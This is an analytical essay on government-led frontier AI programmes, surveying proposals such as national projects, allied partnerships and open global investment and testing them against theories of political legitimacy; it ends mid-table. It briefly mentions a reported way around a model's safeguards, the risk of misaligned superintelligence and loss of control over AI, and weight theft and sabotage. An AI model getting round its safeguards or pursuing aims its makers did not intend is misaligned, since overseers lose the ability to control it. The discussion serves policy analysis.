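# State-led frontier AI programmes and their legitimacy

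## What a state AI programme is, and what legitimacy means

A state AI programme is an effort to build or steer frontier artificial intelligence (AI) in which a government sets the goals and has some of the decision-making power. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The term has no fixed technical definition, and a model that led the field two years ago usually no longer qualifies.

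Developers train such a model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until it predicts text, images or code well. Further training teaches it to carry out tasks. The learned numbers, called model weights, are stored in files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training, so stealing the weights means stealing nearly the whole investment. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a model. It is bulky, expensive and fairly easy to find, so governments that want some control over AI often start with compute.

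Private companies build nearly all frontier models today. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026), the leading laboratories in both countries remain privately owned, though the Chinese ones work under much closer state supervision. Other countries have few comparable companies. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Toronto company Cohere, calls it the largest AI company outside the United States and China. A government that wants its own programme must therefore bargain with firms that already have the staff, chips and model weights, or start far behind them.

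### Degrees of state involvement

The parties bargain over decision rights, which are the powers to decide what is trained, who holds the model, who may use it, when it is released and who receives the income. States acquire these rights gradually, whereas a private developer normally has all of them. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, and kept it from the general public.

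| Degree | What the state does | Decision rights it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Makes rules that bind every developer | Can forbid or delay a use or a release and, under a licensing law, a training run |
| Customer | Buys models or access to them | Sets the terms of its own use, so far as the seller agrees |
| Funder | Gives grants, loans or compute | Attaches conditions to the money, often on location, jobs or access |
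| Part-owner | Holds shares | Receives part of the income; has votes or vetoes only if the share terms grant them |
| Coordinator | Brings firms, universities and agencies into joint work | Chooses the shared priorities and allots pooled compute; each partner keeps its own models |
| Director | Gives private firms binding orders | Decides some or all of what they train, who uses it and when they release it; the owners keep the firm |
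| Operator | Runs the laboratory itself | Has all five rights |

This order is rough. A regulator who must approve every large training run has more control than a shareholder without a vote, and a customer who buys most of a firm's output can dictate terms that aren't in any contract. The higher degrees also have older precedents outside AI. The partners in the Human Genome Project coordinated their work but remained separate organisations. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president act somewhat like a director by putting government orders ahead of those from a firm's other customers. A state can also be an operator while hiring someone else to run the facility. For example, the US government owns the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, which the University of California ran under contract for six decades.

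Real cases often fit several rows at once. Canada began by funding Cohere, offering up to C$240 million for computing capacity in 2024, as Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* recounts. An agreement to look for uses of AI in the public service followed in 2025, and in October 2026 the government promised to buy up to C$1.6 billion of the company's shares. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Ottawa will pay in stages. In return, Cohere will create at least 1,000 technical jobs and put at least C$1.7 billion into Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030, keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The published terms give the government a claim to income and some leverage over location, but no say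 over what Cohere trains or when it releases a model. That is much less control than Evan Solomon, the AI minister, suggested in BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*, where he described the deal as "a seat at the table to control and build this technology".

Ownership and control can be entirely separate, as two American deals of 2025 show. The US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, worth $8.9 billion, which S&P Global reported made it the largest shareholder. But the holding is passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Intel's statement quoted in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In US Steel, the government holds a single "golden share", which carries no economic benefit, according to a memo by the law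 firm Cravath that draws on press reports. Yet the company needs the approval of the president or his delegate for nearly a dozen kinds of action, The Spokesman-Review reported. Nippon Steel, the buyer of US Steel, wanted those powers to lapse after three or four years, but the administration's negotiators insisted that they be permanent.

A government can also receive income from a company without owning shares in it. Under a January 2026 rule, the US Treasury receives part of the proceeds when Nvidia sells certain AI chips to China, although Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* makes clear that the government owns none of the company. A government's influence can also extend beyond its formal rights. In November 2026 the White House played what CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* calls an instrumental role in the return of Nvidia's dismissed chief executive,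 Jensen Huang, although it had no vote on the board.

The same distinction matters for proposals to give the public a share of AI companies. Tom's Hardware compared OpenAI's reported offer of 5% of its equity with a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would put 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies into a public fund. The proposals differ more in kind than in size, because a small holding brings dividends, while half of the votes would let the state block almost any decision the owners make.

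### Soft nationalisation

Nationalisation ordinarily means transferring a private firm or its assets into state ownership. Cheng and Katzke (2024), researchers at the AI governance think tank Convergence Analysis, argue in *Soft Nationalization* that the United States government will instead gain control of the AI laboratories step by step as its security worries grow. They define soft nationalisation as a wide set of policy levers that increase a government's control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry or organisation, and that may achieve the government's main goals without full ownership.

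*Soft Nationalization* sorts the levers into thirteen sets and orders each from mild to severe. For compute, the levers start with a duty to report large clusters, continue through caps and permits, and end with state ownership of the clusters. For management, they range from government advisers to the appointment of executives. Cheng and Katzke think the government will rarely need the most severe levers, because milder ones would meet most security needs. Outright seizure would also remove the competition that they credit for the American lead, and it would mean taking over parts of companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, against fierce legal and political resistance. This reasoning is persuasive for a government with ordinary security concerns, but weaker for one that believes a rival is about to gain decisive power from AI, since governments with such fears have overcome large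 legal and financial obstacles before. Cheng and Katzke themselves keep total nationalisation open as a last resort.

Their term also covers too much, as a reader commented when the article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. If government contracts and routine oversight count, then most American industries are already softly nationalised. They conceded the point for many of the individual levers. Whether the nationalisation of AI has begun depends on how broadly the word is defined. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on procurement and export controls, and concludes that it has, although almost no AI has been nationalised in the strict sense.

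A narrower and more useful sense is growing state control over private AI firms without a transfer of ownership. The test is then whether the state has gained a say in decisions the firms used to make alone. The staged escalation that the Cairo Review essay predicts for the United States illustrates this. In the first stage, visibility, the government learns about the firms' work through reporting duties and model evaluations but gains no say in decisions. The second stage is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over release and access. The third is operational integration, with classified development work and priority claims on chips and power. By this stage the state helps decide what is trained. The fourth is a centralised project, a single national or allied effort that absorbs or replaces the competing developers. The American disputes of 2026 over military use and model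 release were about the middle of this sequence.

### Missions

A mission is a public programme organised around a stated goal, with a budget and a body responsible for reaching it. Apollo is the usual model. President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the 1960s, Congress voted the money, and NASA, the civilian space agency, was responsible for the result, although private contractors built most of the hardware. A mission is a way of organising work, so it can occur at several of the degrees above.

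Governments use the word "mission" more loosely than that. India has an IndiaAI Mission, which offers public funding and compute to domestic developers, the United States has a Genesis Mission for AI in science, and Canada's Prime Minister presents the Cohere investment as part of a mission. Canada's targets for 2030 are for jobs and infrastructure spending, not for what a model should be able to do. Such goals are vague because the frontier is defined by the best system at any given time, so a programme that aims to reach it and stay there has no equivalent of the Moon landing, after which the responsible body could report that it had finished.

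### Legitimacy

Legality, popularity and effectiveness do not settle who has the right to power over frontier AI. A programme is legal when the constitution and statutes allow it, but the law may be silent, out of date or written by the people who benefit from it. The American government's equity stakes in companies are an example. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that counts 41 such holdings, told CBS News that the administration had acquired them without congressional approval, whereas Congress had authorised the 2008 bank rescue. His complaint that elected representatives had no part in the purchases would still apply even if every court upheld them. Popularity is not enough because a majority may support a programme that wrongs a minority, and may withdraw that support within a month. Effectiveness is not enough either, since a government that nobody chose could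 build the best model in the world.

Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to exercise power, judged by a moral or political standard. It has descriptive legitimacy, a concept that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if the people it governs believe it has that right. Propaganda can produce the belief without the right, and a fair institution can lose the public's trust through no fault of its own. Writers on AI often use both senses without distinguishing them. Kalash means descriptive legitimacy when he says that AI companies face a legitimacy crisis which a small public shareholding could ease. His warning that firms might use the shareholding to gain political indulgence concerns normative legitimacy, so the shareholding could win public acceptance and still fail by the normative standard.

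Legitimacy can also be divided by where it comes from. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, roughly government by the people, from output legitimacy, roughly government for the people. Vivien Schmidt, writing on the European Union in 2013, added throughput legitimacy, the quality of what happens between input and output. To illustrate these terms, suppose a country founds a National AI Laboratory with a public budget, its own data centre and custody of the weights of every model it trains.

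Input legitimacy depends on who took part in the decisions. The laboratory has a good deal of it if parliament debated the founding law, knew what it was voting for and heard from the people whose work the models might replace. The laboratory has little if the cabinet set it up with money from a reserve fund and classified its aims.

Throughput legitimacy depends on how the laboratory makes decisions once it exists. When it decides whether to release a new model, for example, the staff might test the model against criteria they published in advance, the director might give reasons for the decision, and an outside auditor might check both. Conflicts of interest also weaken throughput legitimacy, as when a ministry runs the laboratory, buys its models and writes the safety rules, and so judges its own conduct. Kalash proposes that governments keep state shareholdings away from the ministry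 that regulates or procures AI, buy through open tenders, and leave audit trails. These remedies would also apply to a state laboratory.

Output legitimacy depends on results and who benefits from them. The laboratory earns it if hospitals and schools get tools they can use, nobody steals the weights, and the income reaches the public that funded the work. A technically brilliant model would not give the laboratory this legitimacy if only the intelligence services used it.

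Scharpf's two sources of legitimacy, the mandate and the results, can partly make up for each other, so citizens may forgive a weak mandate when the results are good. Schmidt held that throughput, the quality of the procedures, differs because corrupt or biased procedures damage trust however good the mandate and results are, while clean procedures cannot replace either. On this account, secrecy is the hard case for an AI laboratory, because the measures that protect the model weights also hide the decisions.

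### Kinds of evidence

Whether a state should lead frontier AI development, and what would give it the right to, are questions for political theory and argument, and the answers are only as strong as their premises. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for example, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate a US national project as high in risk of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule, and low in risk of misuse by outsiders. These ratings come from their own analysis, so someone who doubts their view of how hard AI is to control has reason to doubt the ratings. Researchers use formal models and war games to study what rival states and firms would do if they had particular aims and information. These methods cannot establish that real governments have those aims.

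Case histories can explain how the Manhattan Project, Apollo and less famous missions worked, and who had the right to make decisions in them. But there are few cases, and historians have written most about the successes. Economists try to measure what the public got for its money. The legal record shows which powers a government has over private laboratories and which it has used, but not whether using them was wise. Observing current programmes can show whether the money, chips and models arrive as promised, but most of these programmes are too new for their results to be judged. Surveys measure descriptive legitimacy, which is whether people believe a programme has the right to act, not whether it actually does. They are least reliable in countries where an honest answer may be dangerous.

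## The case for state leadership and the case against it

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, published a long online essay called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter "The Project" forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. The researchers would not have to become government employees. He thought the arrangement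 might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which case the state would direct the project and be its dominant customer but would not operate it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further than Aschenbrenner in its 2024 annual report. It urged the government to establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission was therefore recommending a programme whose purpose was to win a race, whereas Aschenbrenner had presented his main claim as a prediction of what the government would do.

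The forecast still has until 2028 to come true, but The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation. An executive order that June rejected licences for frontier models and set up a voluntary 30-day procedure for laboratories to give the government access before release. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", which the Review reads as contingency planning. According to Futurism, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Aschenbrenner was therefore right that Washington would want a larger part in frontier AI, but he has so far been wrong about the form, since the laboratories have not merged. He also predicted, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*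 (2024), that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can hardly tell whether he was right, because both the thief and the victim would have reasons to keep such a leak quiet.

### Arguments for state leadership

The security argument for state leadership starts from the fact that whoever steals a model's weights gets nearly all the value of the investment in it. Its other premises are that a hostile state can put more effort into stealing the weights than a company can put into guarding them, and that only governments have some of the best defences, such as intelligence about the attackers. If both are true, a private laboratory's work benefits its country's rivals as well as the laboratory itself.

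Much of the technical support comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which in 2024 defined five levels of security for model weights, SL1 to SL5. A developer needs SL4 or SL5 to protect its weights from a determined state. Belfield (2024) says in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met even SL3, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

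*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. The report drew on 12 months of work and interviews with over 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and data-centre builders. It also describes attacks costing about $20,000 that could disable multibillion-dollar infrastructure for six months. Such sabotage also makes theft easier, because a developer that loses its secure data centre during a race must either stop work or continue in a less secure one.

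Most of the interviews are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted, so readers have to take the claim about penetration largely on trust. The technical points are easier to accept, but they support a weaker conclusion than state leadership. According to Hastings-Woodhouse's summary, RAND found that protection against well-resourced states may be impossible without government assistance. A government can give that assistance without choosing what a laboratory trains.

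Governments may still need to compel laboratories to tighten security. Belfield points out that an American company cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to. A firm that adopted intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and bans on personal devices would also lose recruits and work more slowly, while its competitors would not. A government could solve both problems by imposing the same rules on every laboratory and helping them to comply. Harris and Harris themselves want excellent security around the existing laboratories even if no national project follows.

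Competition also discourages firms from testing for safety, because testing takes time and a firm that stops to test loses ground to one that does not. No firm can make the others wait, so it seems that somebody above the firms must be able to slow them all down. Aschenbrenner writes that the front-runner may want to use some of its lead to solve safety problems but cannot do so with a competitor just behind. In Situational Awareness he argues against relying on a regulator to order the pause, because he expects the decisive period to be more like a war than a licensing procedure, with the situation changing every week and the data ambiguous. His example is a choice about whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look doubtful, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

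That example also shows the weakness of the argument, because the pressure to skip the delay comes from China and merging the American laboratories would not remove it. A government might feel that pressure more strongly than a company does. A national project is safer than competing firms only if it has a comfortable lead over foreign rivals and its leaders are willing to use up that lead on the delay. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

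The democratic argument for state leadership would hold even if every laboratory were secure and careful. Decisions about very powerful AI affect everyone, so the people who make them should answer to everyone, whereas a chief executive answers to a board and its shareholders. Aschenbrenner adds that constitutions, courts and military discipline have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories failed their first test. Belfield ranks private projects lowest for legitimacy because a company would be making decisions for humanity with little guarantee that it would share the benefits.

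State involvement does not automatically create the accountability that proponents of this argument want. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos model, reportedly after Amazon's cloud business had warned officials of a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision between them. Although the company no longer decided alone, it was no clearer to the public who was accountable.

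The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more fundamental reply in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He observes that the United States has 4.2% of the world's people, so an American national project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He expresses this as a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same share, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If 4.2% of people hold equal shares in the whole project and the rest hold nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. On this measure, a company that anyone may invest in is slightly more equal than a perfectly democratic American project.

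The gap is small, and the higher figure is more reliable because the lower one depends on Bostrom's estimate of how shares are distributed. A single number also doesn't show who is at the top. In the national project it is the citizens of one country, with one vote each, while in the company it is the rich of all countries, with votes in proportion to their money. Bostrom's calculation weakens the claim that public ownership by one state represents humanity much more than it weakens the claim that American voters should control what American companies do to them.

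The last argument in favour is that private owners build what sells, which differs from what the public needs, so a public body should own and run the models that matter most. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made this argument in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They doubt that the two companies can ever be sustainably profitable, because models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only a few months behind. If investors come to agree, they argue, the government should take over the companies and separate their research from their computing. The research would go to national laboratories overseen by Congress. The computing would become a utility, much like water or electricity, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. The models could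 then be open, take no advertising money and train only on properly licensed data.

The socialist magazine Jacobin had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI, because developers trained their models on people's collective work, and that any public bailout should therefore bring public ownership.

A collapse would make the companies cheap, which removes one large obstacle to nationalisation. But if good models are nearly interchangeable and rivals give them away, it is not obvious why the public needs to own these two producers. A commenter on Schneier's site argued that somebody would buy the pieces anyway. Schneier and Sanders answer that the value lies in the organisations and their talented staff. Yet they would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied researchers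 leave, so the state might lose the staff who make the companies valuable. The computing half of the proposal is more convincing, because the state would keep the data centres even if staff left.

It is also in tension with the security argument. Aschenbrenner wants the state involved because he thinks the laboratories are about to produce something of decisive value, while Schneier and Sanders want it involved because the laboratories may produce nothing that can be sold at a profit. Both could be right at different times. But a free model only months behind the leader makes stolen weights less valuable, unless a few months' lead can decide a war, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might.

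### Arguments against it

Objections to a state programme usually begin with competence. Frontier development depends on scarce specialists and large, quick investments. Governments hire slowly and budget by the year, so a government laboratory would fall behind. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from people who want the state more involved. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government would be good at running such a project day to day. Cost is another objection. Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget, and private investors have already paid for much of what a project would use.

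This is a strong objection to a state that runs a laboratory itself, but a weaker one to a state that directs private firms, as Harris and Harris suggest. Under their proposal, the Department of Energy would probably supervise, the laboratories would do the research, and investors would receive profits from any model that the project could sell securely. The government would oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command. But officials who leave the research to companies depend on those companies to tell them about it. Harris and Harris heard dozens of private complaints that laboratories use their policy teams to filter what the government learns. They propose direct and constant contact between overseers and researchers, with legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. A state with too few technical staff to run a laboratory may also have too few to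 understand what these researchers tell it.

A second criticism rejects the comparison with weapons. The state is the only proper customer for a weapon, while AI is an input to medicine, software, teaching and most other work. Bostrom reasons that if AGI is basically another general-purpose technology, the normal presumption in favour of competition applies, because several firms will improve it faster than a monopolist and users will keep more of the gains. An agency with military priorities would have little reason to serve those users well.

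Aschenbrenner replies that civilian uses would follow once the dangerous period had passed, as Boeing built the 707 airliner after its bombers. But a government can keep a bomber and license an airliner because they are different machines, whereas a general model uses the same weights for civilian and military work. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because its skill with software extends to finding vulnerabilities that attackers could use. Harris and Harris note a similar difficulty with control, since the operator of a nuclear weapon chooses little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while the user of an AI model can type any instruction. A state that keeps the weights to itself would therefore block many harmless uses to stop a few dangerous ones. That seems hard to justify for the kinds of system most people use at work, but easier to justify for one that could disable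 another country's defences.

A state that owns, buys and regulates the same models has a conflict of interest, because its income and its agencies' wishes both give it reasons to be lenient. Companies may count on this. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Schneier (2026) suspects that they would give up shares because they expect to get more back through favourable policies. He prefers taxes on their energy use together with publicly developed AI. In earlier writing quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), he and Nathan Sanders conceded that the US government is "by no means a perfect beacon of transparency", though they considered the companies worse.

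Institutional design can reduce the conflict. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a national project is desirable, proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or refuse the training of new models. Internal auditors would check the work, and the staff who estimate the risks would be separate from those who manage them. Such a board would be tested when it had to refuse a president who believed that China was ahead. Private ownership does not remove the conflict, because a government that is only a customer can still have an interest in weaker limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, clashed with the company over its refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

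The remaining objection is that rivals will see a national project as a government's pursuit of a decisive advantage, which gives them reason to speed up their own work or sabotage the project. Harris and Harris, who are sympathetic to such a project, accept most of this. They write that electricity use alone would reveal a superintelligence data centre, and that China would then try to catch up and to disrupt it. They mention the work of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a framework in which the threat of sabotage deters each side from seeking dominance. They think that such a balance could be unstable.

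Their answer is that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke China just as much. That may be true of the technology, but their plan also includes offensive operations from the first day and an active effort to delay Chinese progress, because they believe that defence alone would fail. A rival has more to fear from such a plan than from a company selling software. Bostrom thinks that rivals would have stronger reasons to start competing projects if the United States nationalised AI than if they could buy into it. How much stronger is a matter of judgement, since this has not been tested.

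### One project or several

How many frontier developers there should be is a separate question from who should own them. A government can sponsor a single private company or fund several public laboratories. Those who want a single project hope to pool chips and researchers, protect everything within one security perimeter, and gain a lead large enough to allow pauses. Those who want several expect faster progress and lower prices. They also fear that the leaders of a sole project could misuse it, even to seize political power.

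Bostrom takes no side and attributes the disagreement to a more basic one about which danger is greater. People who mainly fear a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims differ from those of its makers, want a front-runner that can wait without losing its lead. Monopoly is the greater worry for those who see AGI as a powerful but ordinary technology.

Two practical points count against the single project. Putting all the work inside one security perimeter gives attackers a single target, and Harris and Harris would place the data centres far from cities partly because they expect attacks on them. A national merger also leaves out foreign developers. If they are only months behind, as Schneier and Sanders say, closing every domestic competitor would give the project at most months in which to proceed cautiously. For a longer lead, a government would have to slow its rivals or combine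 with other countries that have chips and talent.

### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership with allied democracies and the main AI and chip companies. He compares it with private and national projects on seven qualities. In the table, 1 is the best rank and 3 the worst.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: widely accepted as fair, with benefits broadly shared | 3 | 2 | 1 |
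| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no release before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: low risk of instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who run it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied design ranks first on five qualities. Several governments and companies would have to share evidence before a major decision, which would make a reckless order or a secret attack harder to arrange. The allies also have bargaining power, since the Dutch company ASML makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips. Belfield suggests starting with a pilot in which the partners would commit in advance to buy the next generation of chips. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries share the costs and receive access according to their contribution.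 He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

The ranks are Belfield's own judgement, and adding them up would mislead, because a last place for feasibility can outweigh any number of first places. The legitimacy rank is also open to question, because he expects the US government to make the decisions, only consult its allies, and keep the greatest access and benefit for itself. Allies could influence decisions mainly by threatening to leave. The Netherlands or Taiwan would have some leverage this way, but a partner that contributes only money would have much less. Countries outside the alliance, including China, would have no say.

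### Open global investment

In Bostrom's model of open global investment, one or more publicly traded companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments everywhere can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. Some shares would carry one vote and others as many as 1,000, with the most powerful classes reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. He argues that this needs no new institution, since company law and property rights already exist, and that rich and powerful people abroad would have a reason to protect the company rather than sabotage it.

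Bostrom prefers his model to two international ones. A laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, would have trouble keeping secrets because its staff would come from many countries. Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded by governments, is closer to his model because votes depended largely on investment and use, but private investors could not join in the same way. Neither would prevent competing projects (the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with its own system), and Bostrom concedes that his model would not either.

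For the plan to work, foreign investors must believe that the United States will not seize the company once it becomes immensely valuable. Bostrom therefore suggests that the government promise not to nationalise it, that the company place data centres abroad, and even that foreign countries hold cryptographic keys. The data centres would run only while enough of these countries kept sending approval. If at least five of twelve key-holders had to approve, for example, any eight could shut the data centres down by withholding approval.

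These protections conflict with the security argument. Each foreign site is another place from which weights could be stolen, and the national-security agencies would refuse a foreign veto over American data centres. Bostrom allows for this by dispersing the data centres only as far as security permits, but less dispersal provides less assurance. The model also depends on a government that can halt a dangerous training run but cannot take over the company. A state that can do the first will usually find a way to do the second, whatever it has promised. Open investment therefore looks most workable while AI remains an ordinary, if very profitable, business, and least workable in the emergency that Aschenbrenner predicts.

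A government unsure which of these worlds it is in could prepare for a national project without starting one. Harris and Harris recommend steps that would be useful either way, such as securing the existing laboratories, opening direct channels to their researchers and gathering better intelligence on Chinese progress. They hope that better intelligence would also give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all, if it seemed impossible to control. But teams studying the question told them that nobody could bring an existing data centre up to the necessary standard, and new ones take years to supply and build. A government that wants the option of a secure national project in an emergency would therefore have to start paying for new data centres well before it knew whether it needed them.

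## Legitimacy in liberal democracies

Even some companies that would lose power as a result support the claim that elected governments should make the largest decisions about AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that representative government, rather than any single laboratory or interest group, should determine the pace of AI. Its specific proposals are more cautious. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release, but it could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model anyway. Someone could accept OpenAI's principle but reject this design, because calling a process "democratic" does not specify who must approve which decisions.

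Political philosophers have several accounts of what gives a government the right to rule, and these accounts lead to different verdicts on the same programme. To compare them, suppose that parliament voted by a narrow majority to found the National AI Laboratory imagined earlier. The director reports to the prime minister and keeps the newest model's capabilities classified. The laboratory lends its models to the army and to the benefits agency, which uses them to find people it has overpaid.

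### Four tests of one laboratory

The American philosopher John Rawls wrote for societies whose members will never agree about religion or morality. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, a government uses power properly when it acts under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. The essentials are the basic rights and the structure of government. Ordinary laws take their legitimacy from the constitution under which parliament passes them, so citizens who think the laboratory wasteful or dangerous cannot call it illegitimate merely because they lost the vote. They would have grounds to do so if the laboratory changed the constitution in practice, for example by allowing the prime minister to govern without the cooperation of parliament or the civil service.

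In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its orders than by relying on your own judgement. This does not apply to matters where deciding for yourself is more important than acting well on those reasons.

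Suppose the laboratory finds that a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses and orders hospitals to stop using it. The hospitals want to treat patients safely and the laboratory knows more about the fault, so the order binds them. But the laboratory has no special knowledge of who deserves the income from its models, so an order on that subject would not be binding in the same way. On Raz's account, then, the laboratory has authority over some people on some subjects. Daniel Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, calls cases where a state's laws do not morally bind people "authority gaps", and considers whether the democratic origin of a law could close some of them. A parliamentary vote might make a decision about the income binding even though parliament is no better informed than anyone else.

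For Raz, a democratic vote matters only if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his test therefore fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. This matters for AI because few legislators understand how developers train a model, so an unelected board of experts could pass Raz's test where a badly informed parliament would fail it. But someone must first decide that the experts know better, and the people who must obey them would struggle to check this.

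Democratic theorists hold that the vote is valuable in itself. Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way each of them can see. Because they disagree about what justice requires, it can do this only by giving them an equal say in common decisions, along with liberal rights and minimum economic resources. On this view, a state AI laboratory gets its authority from the vote, even if experts would have designed a better laboratory.

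Christiano also holds that parliament's decision loses all of this authority if parliament knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, for example by letting the laboratory's model track the opposition's supporters. The published summary of his book *The Constitution of Equality* adds that democratic authority is weakened, but not ended, when a minority always loses or when people are left without a basic minimum.

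Corey Brettschneider, in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, agrees that a court may sometimes strike down such a law, but he thinks the law keeps some authority, which is outweighed by the duty to uphold democratic values. If the director ordered a researcher to build the tracking tool, Christiano would say she has no duty to obey, while Brettschneider would say she has a duty but a stronger reason to refuse. Christiano replies with the example of a legislature that bars one blameless citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision had some authority, that authority could outweigh so small a wrong, yet the wrong seems enough to overturn the decision. His reply is convincing for clear violations. For doubtful ones, which are more likely in a new technical field, Brettschneider's weighing would be closer to what the researcher has to do. Other philosophers,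 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains, hold that a state may be permitted to issue a command that citizens have no obligation to follow.

The benefits agency raises a problem that is not central to any of these accounts. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what people who govern others by computer use that power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. A good purpose answers only the first question. Lazar also requires that any reasonably competent citizen be able to find out whether those in power are acting legitimately and with proper authority, which he calls a publicity requirement. This goes further than Rawls, who, as Lazar reads him, wants the state's coercive acts to be justifiable but does not require officials to explain how they decided on them.

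Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to send thousands of debt notices to people it believed it had overpaid. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, which in Lazar's account the government had no right to do. Nobody had to understand a neural network to find this out. Lazar wants to know which rules and data a system uses, whether a slight change in the data would reverse the outcome, and which people are responsible. He also wants an audit trail from each decision back to the voters. Our laboratory could therefore satisfy Rawls, Raz and Christiano by having a valid law, accurate results and no rights violations, but still fail Lazar's test because outsiders could not discover how the benefits agency used the model.

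One objection to Lazar is that people care more about accuracy than about explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that medicine has trials to verify the results, and that patients have reason to trust their doctors and share interests with them. A benefits agency may share few interests with the people it investigates, and no trial can establish what a suspect would have done if the authorities had left him alone.

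### Conditions that can be checked

These theories support conditions that a journalist, a court or an opposition party could test a state AI programme against, although they do not contain a checklist for one.

| Condition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
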